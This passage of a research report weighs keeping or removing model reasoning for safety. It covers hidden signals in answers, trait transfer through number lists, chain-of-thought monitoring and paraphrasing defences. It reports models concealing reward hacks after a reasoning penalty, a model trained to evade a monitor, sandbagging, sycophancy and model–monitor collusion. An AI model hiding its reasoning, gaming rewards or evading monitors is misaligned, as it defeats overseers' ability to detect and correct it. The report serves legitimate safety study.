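If the auditor scores both of them on the chemistry question instead, the letter helps them equally and the gap is zero. The measure finds hidden information only when the auditor tests for the right thing. Anwar and colleagues proved that for any finite set of test tasks, some hidden content would produce no gap on those tasks but would produce one on another. Adding tasks can therefore reduce the hidden content an auditor misses, but can't eliminate it.

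The gap is also zero when the hidden content doesn't affect anyone's decision on the task, such as a watermark that identifies the model's provider. It can be zero when the content is useful only when combined with a fact missing from the test. But a sentinel that is less able than the receiver can produce a gap even when nothing is hidden.

In the researchers' experiments, the measure mostly behaved as intended. They trained one model to keep track of a coin using code words. A sentinel without that training missed 92% of the benefit the model got from its own notes. Another model wrote summaries of loan applications in a tone that revealed the decision. An untrained copy could predict the decision from the summary 88% of the time, as often as the trained model, so there was no positive gap. Under this definition, a signal that any capable reader can use is not steganographic.

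To apply the test to bare answers, a deployer needs a receiver that can decode them. If the model is writing encoded notes for itself, the deployer can use that same model. If the message is meant for an unknown accomplice, the deployer has no receiver that knows the code, and the answer's bit count may be the only firm limit on how much it can hide.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

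Outputs can also convey information unintentionally, without the receiver consciously reading it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait by training on another model's outputs that have nothing to do with the trait. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

In the experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that breaks the required format. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without giving it that instruction, and ask for its favourite animal. In many cases, the student names the teacher's favourite much more often than a student trained on neutral lists does.

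Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B. They also used code and reasoning traces as training data, and transmitted misalignment as well as animal preferences. Strict formatting did not prevent the effect, although *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data.

The main condition was that teacher and student started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that in this case one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

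*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) later confirmed the effect but found it uneven. Qwen2.5-7B again picked up animal preferences, and it also picked up preferences for politicians. A student model answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time after training on the outputs of a teacher with that preference, compared with 0.06% after neutral training. But chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers, students chose a few animals less often after training, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

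In a result that bears directly on the capacity argument, they found that lists of one-digit numbers transmitted more strongly than lists of three-digit numbers for all but one animal. They had expected the reverse, because one-digit numbers leave less room to encode anything. They suggest that the smaller range concentrates the signal in fewer tokens.

The result is less surprising given how much information the lists can carry. Ten one-digit numbers can carry at most about 33 bits, and ten three-digit numbers about 100. Each student trained on 10,000 lists, and picking one animal out of ten takes less than four bits. Even the one-digit lists could carry far more information than the trait required, so restricting the format of each answer offers little protection once someone collects thousands of answers as training data.

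Inspecting the numbers doesn't help much either. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the panda-loving teacher's lists from neutral ones, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Checking individual answers would miss this kind of signal because it is spread across the whole collection.

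Traits can also pass through outputs other than numbers. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found transfer in eight further tasks, including lists of names and summaries of news stories. A preference for whales passed through the summaries at close to 100%, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. A teacher's paraphrases of unrelated text can transmit traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports strong transmission for two of five traits, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicates the effect with a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B.

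Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experiments train the student with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found that the effect usually required the same system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the matching prompt, but in 12.9% with an empty one.

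Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be strictly necessary. They also got it between different models, although it was far weaker:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
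| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is in the probability that a student names the teacher's animal, compared with control students trained on neutral lists. Number lists may also understate the risk of traits passing between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

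Egan and colleagues propose a countermeasure for developers who train on a teacher's outputs. The developer trains copies of one base model on several different datasets from the teacher, finds the change in weights that is most consistent across the copies, and removes that change from a new student. This suppressed the animal preference with almost no effect on the student's performance, and the developer doesn't need to know the trait in advance. Egan and colleagues tested the method on only one model, with LoRA.

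This affects developers who train another model on a model's answers, even if they delete the chain of thought first. It doesn't affect people who only read the answers.

### Which threats become smaller

Answer-only output makes long messages impractical when the answers are short. A 500-word letter takes about 24,000 bits as uncompressed plain text. A model would need at least 12,000 four-option answers to send it, or about 66,000 if it could get no more than 5% of them wrong.

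A single-letter answer also leaves no room for encoded working notes, except in a long conversation where the model can see its earlier answers and could use them as notes. A deployer can prevent this by asking each question in a new conversation.

A bare answer can still carry a short hidden signal. One bit is enough for a go-ahead to an accomplice, and ten bits are enough to select one of 1,024 plans that both sides already have. Repeated queries increase the number of bits that can be sent, so the exposure depends on how many answers the same receiver can see, even if each question starts a new conversation.

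The choice of answer can also do harm without encoding a message. A company might ask a model which of two suppliers to use, and the model might favour one of them for a reason it never states. The output is just a supplier's name, so there is no extra text to delete. If both suppliers are acceptable, checking the answer for errors won't reveal the bias either.

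## Why deployers keep reasoning: performance, cost and monitoring

A company that has its model answer without reasoning loses accuracy on difficult work, which customers have most reason to pay for. A loss of 20 to 43 percentage points, as on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, would be hard to explain to customers who could switch to a rival that kept the reasoning. However, the company would save time and money on every reply, and some products need speed more than accuracy.

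Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some idea of how far a developer without reasoning models would fall behind. It tracked progress on four measures and compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best overall fit. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the rest.

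Written reasoning may not explain all of the acceleration. Developers introduced it within months of two other changes, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, and the analysis can't separate their effects. The measures that show faster progress also lean towards mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change.

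Developers also encourage customers to use reasoning. OpenAI describes medium reasoning effort as the default for most workloads. It recommends turning reasoning off only where speed is critical and reasoning wouldn't help, and lists voice, fast information retrieval and classification as common uses for that setting.

### Delay, price and private material

Delay matters most in live conversation. Giga kept reasoning off because it delayed the start of its assistants' answers by one to four seconds. Some waits are much longer. In *Disable thinking for Gemma 4*, a post on a Google developer forum, letanloc asked how to switch reasoning off because the model was spending more than 60 seconds on a simple question.

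Reasoning also costs money, even when the customer never sees it. Anthropic bills reasoning tokens as output, according to its documentation page *Thinking*. OpenAI does the same, and its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens per response. At a hypothetical $50 per million tokens, a 200-token answer costs one cent, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning add another 50 cents. A customer who sets the token limit too low can pay for reasoning and get no answer, because the model may hit the limit before it starts to reply.

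A model can also copy private material, such as parts of a customer's file or a company's internal instructions, into its reasoning, and anyone who stores the trace then has another copy to protect. The assistant's notes on its transfer policy, which the Giga customer received, are a mild example.

A provider can hide the reasoning from customers without switching it off, and the largest ones already do. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a second model or nothing. OpenAI doesn't return the reasoning text through its API. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the model's reasoning and an optional summary.

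Withholding the raw reasoning from customers weakens one argument for removing it. A covert message in the raw text can't reach a customer who never receives that text, although part of it might survive in a summary. Withholding the text doesn't prevent encoded reasoning, because the model still uses the text as it writes the answer. The model may also be able to use it later in the conversation. Anthropic has customers send the encrypted reasoning back with later messages in multi-turn conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use available reasoning from earlier turns by default.

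Deployers who mainly want to save time or money can shorten the reasoning instead of removing it. Both companies offer effort settings for this, and Anthropic advises customers to try a lower setting first.

### Which leading models still have an off setting

Many deployers no longer have the choice, at least with the strongest models. The table combines Anthropic's and OpenAI's model documentation, including OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*:

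| Developer | Reject the off setting | Accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |

Deployers can turn off reasoning in Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 only at high effort or below. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not accept the off setting, but a different setting stops it from reasoning before it replies. With this setting, it still writes short progress updates when it uses tools.

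Other developers have made similar choices. Google Cloud says customers can't turn off thinking in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which are older than Gemini 4. Tinfoil, a company that hosts models, says Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always use reasoning.

A deployer who insists on turning reasoning off may therefore also have to use a weaker model, which reduces accuracy further. Artificial Analysis' score for GPT-6 Astra with reasoning off is hard to interpret because, according to the documentation, OpenAI's interface now rejects requests to run that model without reasoning.

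Customers can partly get around the restriction on some models. Claude Fable 5 has no setting to turn reasoning off, but if a customer requires it to begin with a tool call (a request to run an outside program), the response contains no reasoning block. Anthropic doesn't support this on Fable 5.1 or 5.2.

Where a model still allows reasoning to be turned off, doing so can make it less reliable in ways that accuracy tests don't measure. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 with thinking off occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, so the tool presumably never runs. Haiku 5.5 can skip a necessary tool call when the customer also asks for output in JSON, a common structured format.

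### What a reasoning monitor can read

Besides performance and price, safety is a reason to keep the chain of thought. If a model favours one supplier for a reason it does not state in its answer, that reason might appear in its chain of thought. Removing the chain of thought would prevent the model from hiding information there, but would also remove this evidence.

More than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere made this case in July 2025 in *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They point out that misbehaving models often write down what they are doing, with examples such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In the second example, a log of actions would show only the payment, while the reasoning also reveals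 that someone had planted an instruction on a web page.

A separate reasoning block may be more candid than a reply because developers train the two differently. They train replies to look helpful and harmless, so a model that shows its working in the reply learns to make the working look good too. When developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, they mostly reward the final result and don't train the reasoning directly, so the model has less incentive to keep an improper plan out of it.

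This is a problem for deployers who turn reasoning off, because many models then move their reasoning into the reply, where there is less reason to trust it for monitoring.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the reasoning to contain useful evidence. A transformer has to write down its intermediate results on hard enough tasks, and it often does so on easier tasks even though it doesn't need to. A monitor can benefit from this tendency on easier tasks but can't depend on it, because a model might lose it if training rewarded shorter reasoning or if the model detected that someone was reading.

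The researchers recommend monitoring as an extra layer of safety alongside other methods, because it has limits. Even on a hard task, a model might write only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, and this becomes a bigger problem as companies trust models with more important decisions. Future models might also learn to disguise the steps they write.

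New architectures could undermine the argument from necessity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. If a model can do more serial work internally, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

This problem affects safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. For a safety case that relies on monitoring, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests of what dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought. A developer who keeps the reasoning therefore needs answer-only tests almost as much as one who removes it.

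### Steps that a model can't do without

Emmons and several co-authors developed the necessity argument in another paper from July 2025. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) describe that paper's reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. Earlier studies had caught models writing misleading explanations, but on questions that the models could answer without writing anything. A model that has to write out its reasoning to reach the answer is much less free to replace it with something else, like a pupil who has to work out a sum on paper.

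The evidence available at the time supported this. Bürger and colleagues identify two sets of experiments, one of them by Emmons and co-authors, in which the written steps were demonstrably necessary. Monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect in both.

Their own experiments show that the argument fails when a model needs a chain of thought for the task but not for the influence that the monitor is looking for. Suppose a model has to diagnose a patient from laboratory results in unfamiliar units, and needs written steps to convert them. Once it has the converted values, it may be able to take the patient's sex into account in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything about it.

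To test this, the researchers gave four open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families difficult classification tasks, with and without particular facts in the prompt. They then calculated the smallest share of target answers that a fact must have influenced:

minimum share influenced = (target-answer rate with the fact − rate without it) ÷ rate with the fact

Suppose a model diagnoses a case correctly in 50 of 100 attempts when the prompt gives the patient's sex, and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't. At least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%, then depended on that fact. The researchers divided the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the influence by this minimum share, and capped the score at 1. If one of the 50 correct answers had reasoning that acknowledged it, the score would be 2% ÷ 20%, or 0.1.

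To ensure that the reasoning was necessary, the researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without it. On a medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the remaining correct answers, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

No chain of thought can list everything that affected an answer, and the result depends on the researchers' assumption that an influence of this size is important enough to mention. The tasks were also harmless stand-ins for misconduct. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when the misconduct takes many consecutive steps. A planned cyberattack would probably fit that description. An unstated preference for one supplier looks much more like the patient's sex, so a deployer shouldn't count on finding it in the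 reasoning.

### Detection from actions and detection from reasoning

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, tested monitoring across a broad set of tasks. It measures monitorability by how accurately a monitor can predict specific things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and outputs. Most of the models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

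Longer chains of thought generally made detection easier. This gives deployers an option between full reasoning and none. A smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one reasoning briefly, and its behaviour is easier to monitor, but this approach uses more computing power overall.

Reading the reasoning helps more with some types of misconduct than others. Reviewing earlier work, Bürger and colleagues report that monitors reliably caught reward hacking on programming tasks but had mixed results with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

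A more direct way to examine the effect of length is to shorten one model's reasoning and see what happens. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B by training it to solve problems with fewer reasoning tokens. They adapted a scoring method from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which has a language model judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Combining the two ratings gives a score from 0 to 4:

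| Test | Before shortening | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores fell slightly on every test, and least on MMLU-Pro, where many questions need little step-by-step reasoning. The ratings also describe reasoning about exam questions, and a trace can be rated highly while omitting the one detail that would expose misconduct. Emmons and Zimmermann's team similarly regard their method as a complement to tests with models that are trying to evade a monitor.

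### How well models control their chains of thought

Even if a model has to write its reasoning down, it might choose words that a monitor won't recognise as suspicious. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested whether models have that much control. Its test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark, such as GPQA or SWE-bench Verified, with an instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to reason only in lower-case letters, avoid certain words relevant to the problem or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of attempts in which the reasoning followed the instruction.

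The 13 models did badly, with the frontier models scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models had often understood the instruction, since they remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it and then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised their scores slightly. Using software to search for prompts that produced more control also helped, but the gains mostly did not carry over to new kinds of instruction.

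Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning than smaller ones, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. A longer chain of thought has more room for hidden information, but it is harder for a model to keep all of it in a chosen form.

The study tests whether models can follow a user's instructions about their reasoning, not whether a model with its own reasons to hide something could hide it. OpenAI acknowledges this, and that the test covers only a narrow set of ways to control reasoning. Avoiding a keyword seems closer to concealment than writing in lower case does, so an average over all the instructions could obscure an important difference.

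There are already signs that the low scores may not last. Although the small open model OLMo-3-7B lost more than nine tenths of its control over its reasoning during reinforcement learning, Pachocki and colleagues, also at OpenAI, later found that reinforcement learning can increase control. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody noticed at its release because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. OpenAI has published controllability results with its new models since GPT-5.4 Thinking, as an early warning.

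### Google's accidental penalty

A developer can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by penalising what it says. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The penalty made the model less open about its shortcuts without making it take fewer.

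Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of the model's hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model did not mention about 11 of the original 100, compared with about 46 of the later 126. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would still have seen a 61% improvement.

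Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This makes it much more likely that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning hacking, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case by training the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed these failures. The monitor caught 1.4% of its hacks. Because they chose this version for its concealment, the figure shows how badly monitoring can fail and should not be read as a typical rate.

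### Penalising reasoning and leaving it out

Google's result is not evidence about answer-only output, because it involves a penalty during training, which changes the model's weights. When the model loses reward for mentioning a shortcut, training makes it less likely to mention shortcuts but may not make it less likely to take them, because they still earn reward. The change persists in every later conversation.

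Omitting the reasoning at the time of use doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't learn from it that candour is penalised. Its reasoning should be as informative as before when the deployer turns it back on. If the reasoning was penalised in training instead, a monitor may read a clean chain of thought and wrongly conclude that nothing happened. A monitor that sees only the answer has no reasoning to read, but can at least know that it must check the answer some other way.

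The distinction blurs when a deployer trains a model to stop reasoning. Giga fine-tuned its model to prefer replies without leaked reasoning, and did so for its customers, without considering monitoring. But Korbak and colleagues warn that training pressure on a model's replies can also affect its chain of thought, because the same weights often produce both. A deployer who wants to restore reasoning later for audits would be safer with an output restriction, which doesn't change the model's weights.

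Showing a model's reasoning to the public can also put pressure on developers to sanitise it. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers make chains of thought visible so that users could report problems. They took no position because embarrassing or legally awkward reasoning might push companies to train models to produce reasoning that looks safe.

### When removal costs little oversight

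The arguments for monitoring don't apply equally to every deployment. A reviewer who reads a sensible-looking chain of thought may approve an answer they would otherwise have checked. In the diagnosis experiments, such a reviewer would have found no hint in the reasoning that the patient's sex had affected the answer. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn against a false sense of safety. If a deployer can test every answer directly, such as by running a program against a thorough set of hidden tests, the reasoning adds less, and the risk of false reassurance may outweigh the benefit.

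Deployers also lose more by removing reasoning when the task is harder. A model doesn't need written steps for an easy classification task, so removing them reduces accuracy only a little. The monitor loses only weak evidence, because it was relying on the model's tendency to write out steps it didn't need. On a hard problem with many dependent steps, removing the reasoning reduces accuracy the most and also takes away the evidence that is hardest to disguise.

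Chains of thought also help with oversight only if someone reads them. A company that runs an open model on its own machines and deletes every chain of thought unread loses no oversight by turning reasoning off. If it logs them instead, they have some value even if nobody reads them at the time, because investigators could consult them after an incident. But the company then has to secure the log, including any private material the model copied into it.

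Customers who switch off a closed model's reasoning may be removing evidence that the provider monitors. They may not realise this, because they can't read the raw reasoning themselves. OpenAI lists chain-of-thought monitoring among its safeguards, and its systems check GPT-6 Astra's activity for misalignment after the fact and trigger alerts when necessary.

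## Defences that keep the reasoning

A deployer can limit what hidden information gets out while still letting the model reason, which keeps the accuracy and evidence that reasoning provides. The deployer can withhold the reasoning from outsiders, have a second model rewrite it, remove it only for easy tasks, or restrict the answer that follows it. These measures block different things, and the deployer can combine them.

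### Withholding the reasoning from outsiders

Under withholding, the model reasons as usual, a monitor reads the chain of thought, and everyone else gets only the answer. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims into four categories. The model writes 10,000 tokens about each claim, the insurer's monitor reads them, and an outside broker receives only a single letter indicating the category. The broker can learn at most 2 bits from that letter, the same limit as if the model had never reasoned.

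Against an outside accomplice, withholding the reasoning works as well as removing it and doesn't reduce accuracy. It may work slightly better, because a model that reasons makes fewer guesses in which it could hide information.

Withholding the reasoning doesn't stop the model from encoding it or hiding a signal in the answer. An agent can also copy material from its reasoning into emails, files or code comments that outsiders can read, so the deployer has to treat all of these outputs as part of the answer.

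A monitor that reads the reasoning can also receive hidden messages in it. If the insurer uses a second copy of the same model as the monitor, that copy might cooperate with the first after reading a covert message. A smaller, separately trained monitor is less likely to understand such a message but more likely to miss misconduct.

Apart from the expense of running a monitor, the drawbacks affect mostly users and outside researchers. When Anthropic decided to show Claude's raw thinking, it argued that this would help people understand and check the answers, and said its own researchers had used contradictions between a model's thinking and its statements to look for deception. Outsiders can't do either if the trace is hidden from them. In the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, one commenter remembers the public reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as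 unusually legible, but never measured its legibility and no longer can.

### The first study of rewriting

In the rewriting defence, a second model rewords the chain of thought before anyone uses it. The rewording should keep the meaning but remove any information that depended on the exact wording. Roger and Greenblatt published the first study of this defence against encoded reasoning in 2023, after first showing that models can encode their reasoning.

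GPT-3.5-Turbo was trained to tell users what they wanted to hear on political questions. Each user's biography revealed their politics only indirectly. For example, someone born in 1946 might say they liked the president elected when they were 18. To pick the flattering answer, the model first had to work out that the election was in 1964 and that the user was therefore liberal.

When the model answered directly, it matched the user's beliefs 54% of the time, little better than chance. A second copy learned to put an innocent-looking stand-in for the election year in its reply before answering. It matched the user's beliefs 80% of the time, though a reader would have seen no reasoning. A third copy wrote the same kind of text, but chosen at random, and did no better than the model that answered directly, so the gain came from the hidden information and not from the extra tokens.

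The 80% is an average over six training runs, and in two of them the model never learned to use the code accurately. If those two stayed at about 54%, the other four averaged about 93%. However, Roger and Greenblatt designed the code and supplied 2,000 worked examples, so their result shows that a fairly weak model could use encoded reasoning once taught, but not that a model would invent it.

### Three bits per kilobyte

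To test the defence, the researchers needed something better at hiding information than GPT-3.5-Turbo. They wrote programs that used six methods to hide random strings of bits in a language model's answers, and matching programs that tried to recover the strings. Before each recovery attempt, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the answer. In one version of the defence, it only paraphrased the text. In the other, it was also given the question and kept only what was relevant to it.

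Rewriting almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer. The answers were roughly a kilobyte long, and the researchers put the limit at about 3 bits per kilobyte. This limit is for rewriting with access to the question, combined with a check that penalises abnormal-looking answers.

At that rate, the election year in their own demonstration would hardly have fitted. It had 18 possible values, or about 4.2 bits, so the model would have needed 1.4 kilobytes of text to carry it. A 10,000-token chain of thought, at roughly four characters per token, is about 40 kilobytes long and could carry some 120 bits, enough for 15 characters of plain text. That is about 3% to 4% of what the same reasoning could plausibly hide if it were not rewritten, but still 60 times the 2 bits that a single letter from A to D can carry.

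An average this low can still include occasional successes. Some of the methods were meant to send 30 bits at a time. If the whole string survived in one answer out of 20 and nothing survived in the other 19, the researchers' formula would give an average of about 1.2 bits per answer. Such a channel would be more useful than the average suggests to a sender who could try many times or needed to succeed only once.

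It is unclear whether the tests were too hard or too easy on the defence. The programs could run long computations and share secrets in advance, which a model might not be able to do. But a future model with a subtler grasp of language might find methods that no researcher thought of.

### What rewriting costs

Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-4 compare the original and rewritten answers with reference answers. On general instructions, the rewritten answers did 8% worse. On mathematics questions, rewriting by GPT-3.5-Turbo kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers. Rewriting also did better than deleting GPT-4's reasoning or having the weaker model write new reasoning to go with GPT-4's final answer.

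But these scores measure how good an explanation looked. For the mathematics questions, the researchers deliberately ignored whether the final answer was correct, so their results can't be compared with the accuracy losses from answer-only output on GPQA or MATH-500.

In October 2023, having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite GPT-4's output added about 5% to the price. It added about 50% to the delay, because the cheaper model was only twice as fast. Those models and prices are out of date, but the delay will remain a problem wherever the rewriter isn't much faster than the model whose output it rewrites.

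The rewriter also has to be weak enough to trust, and a weak rewriter can't restate everything. Suppose a model illustrates an economic principle with the price of herring in 1880s Norway. The choice of example might carry a signal, but the rewriter may not know enough to supply a different one. The order of two instructions in a program might also carry a signal, and only someone who understands the whole program can tell whether swapping them is safe. Rewriting also does more damage where the exact words matter, as in a poem.

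*Conceptual Steganography* (2026) has since found that rewriting which preserves a text's meaning does not remove all the hidden information in it.

### When the second model steps in

Rewriting the chain of thought once, after it is finished, protects an outside reader from covert messages. Like cutting text from a finished reply, it comes too late to disrupt encoded reasoning, which the model has already used. To disrupt that reasoning, a second model has to rewrite the text while the first is still working, so that the first continues from the rewritten version.

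Sheffield and colleagues explain why the reasoning has to be rewritten often. Between two rewrites, a model could do a good deal of hidden reasoning and then state only the result in plain English. The rewriter would erase the hidden steps but keep the result.

Frequent rewriting takes a lot of computation. A model normally stores the results of its earlier computation and reuses them for each new token. After a rewrite, the stored results no longer match the text, so the model has to process the text again. If the second model restates the whole trace after every 500 tokens, it does so 20 times over 10,000 tokens of reasoning and writes about 105,000 tokens in total. Restating only the newest block each time would take about 10,000. Sheffield and colleagues expect deployers to use repeated rewriting sparingly, for instance in important security applications.

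Another suggested use of rewriting is as a spot check. If a model needs hidden reasoning to sabotage research papers, and has to sabotage many of them to do serious harm, a deployer could run some of the work with rewriting and some without, and compare the results. A large difference would be a warning. But this could easily miss a model that used coded reasoning only once, when it mattered most.

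A weak rewriter may miss important things, while a strong one, such as a copy of the suspected model, might collude with that model. The deployer should also keep the original text, because the rewriter may delete a revealing remark that the model didn't need for its answer.

### Rewriting during training or only at use

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, from October 2025, compares two times at which a developer could introduce the rewriter. Using it during training puts pressure on the model to write clearly, because a model that drifts into private shorthand will get back a garbled restatement, do worse on its task and earn less reward. But training with the rewriter may also teach the model a code that survives rewriting. The roadmap cites an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two models trained against a rewriter still colluded.

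If the developer adds the rewriter only when people use the model, the model has had no practice working from rewritten reasoning. If its accuracy still holds up, that is some evidence that it wasn't relying on encoded reasoning. But training won't have discouraged encoded reasoning, so the developer may find out only after training that the model depends on it. A compromise is to train with one rewriter and deploy with a very different one, in the hope that the second will break any code the model learned to get past the first.

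Another proposal in the roadmap divides the work among three models. The first reasons, the second paraphrases the reasoning in several ways, and the third reads one paraphrase and writes the answer. Training updates the first and third models but not the second. Because different models write the reasoning and the answer, training the answer to look good puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good too.

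A developer can also restrict the reasoning without rewording it. The roadmap describes splitting a task into parts and giving each to a separate copy of the model, which sees only what it needs for that part. An encoded note can then reach another copy only if it is in the text that copy receives. Alternatively, the developer could require the model to set out a procedure, such as a decision tree, before filling in its inputs, so that the stated steps actually produce the answer. Both methods differ greatly from how developers now train models. The roadmap warns of substantial losses in performance, and it is unclear whether either method would work for general problem solving.

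### Whether Claude's reasoning depends on its wording

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic tested whether one of its models was already getting some of its accuracy from encoded reasoning. Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 chains of thought that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers in mathematics. They then took the base model, from before its reasoning training, and trained one copy on the original texts and another on the paraphrases.

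The copy trained on paraphrases scored almost the same on MATH as the other copy, which suggests that the original wording carried nothing the model needed. A reply below the post implies a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with more than 50 points between answering with and without a chain of thought.

The same reply turns this into a rough upper limit. Suppose that paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of whatever signals the wording carried. Encoded reasoning could then account for at most five times the gap:

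5 × 1.4 = 7 percentage points

This is only a sketch, as the reply acknowledges, because a small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of the 50-point benefit. The result also depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the gap were 5 points instead of 1.4, the same calculation would allow encoded reasoning to account for 25 points.

The researchers also trained copies on empty chains of thought and on chains that only counted from 1 to 3,000. Both kinds of copy did badly, so the model needed the content of its reasoning and not just the extra positions to compute in. Randomly deleting 5% of the words from the training texts reduced a smaller model's accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more. But the losses were about the same for original and paraphrased texts, so they may only show that damaged text is hard to learn from.

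The experiment did not include paraphrasing Claude's reasoning while Claude was using it. The researchers tried this briefly, but found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without paraphrasing. A drop in accuracy under live paraphrasing could therefore be caused by the unfamiliar format distracting the model, rather than by the paraphrasing. To separate the two effects, the researchers suggest training the model on reasoning divided into blocks before starting to paraphrase the blocks.

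Anthropic has since repeated the training comparison on much stronger models. Copies trained on the original reasoning and copies trained on paraphrased reasoning each solved about 86.4% of mathematics problems, according to *Section 4b* of an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

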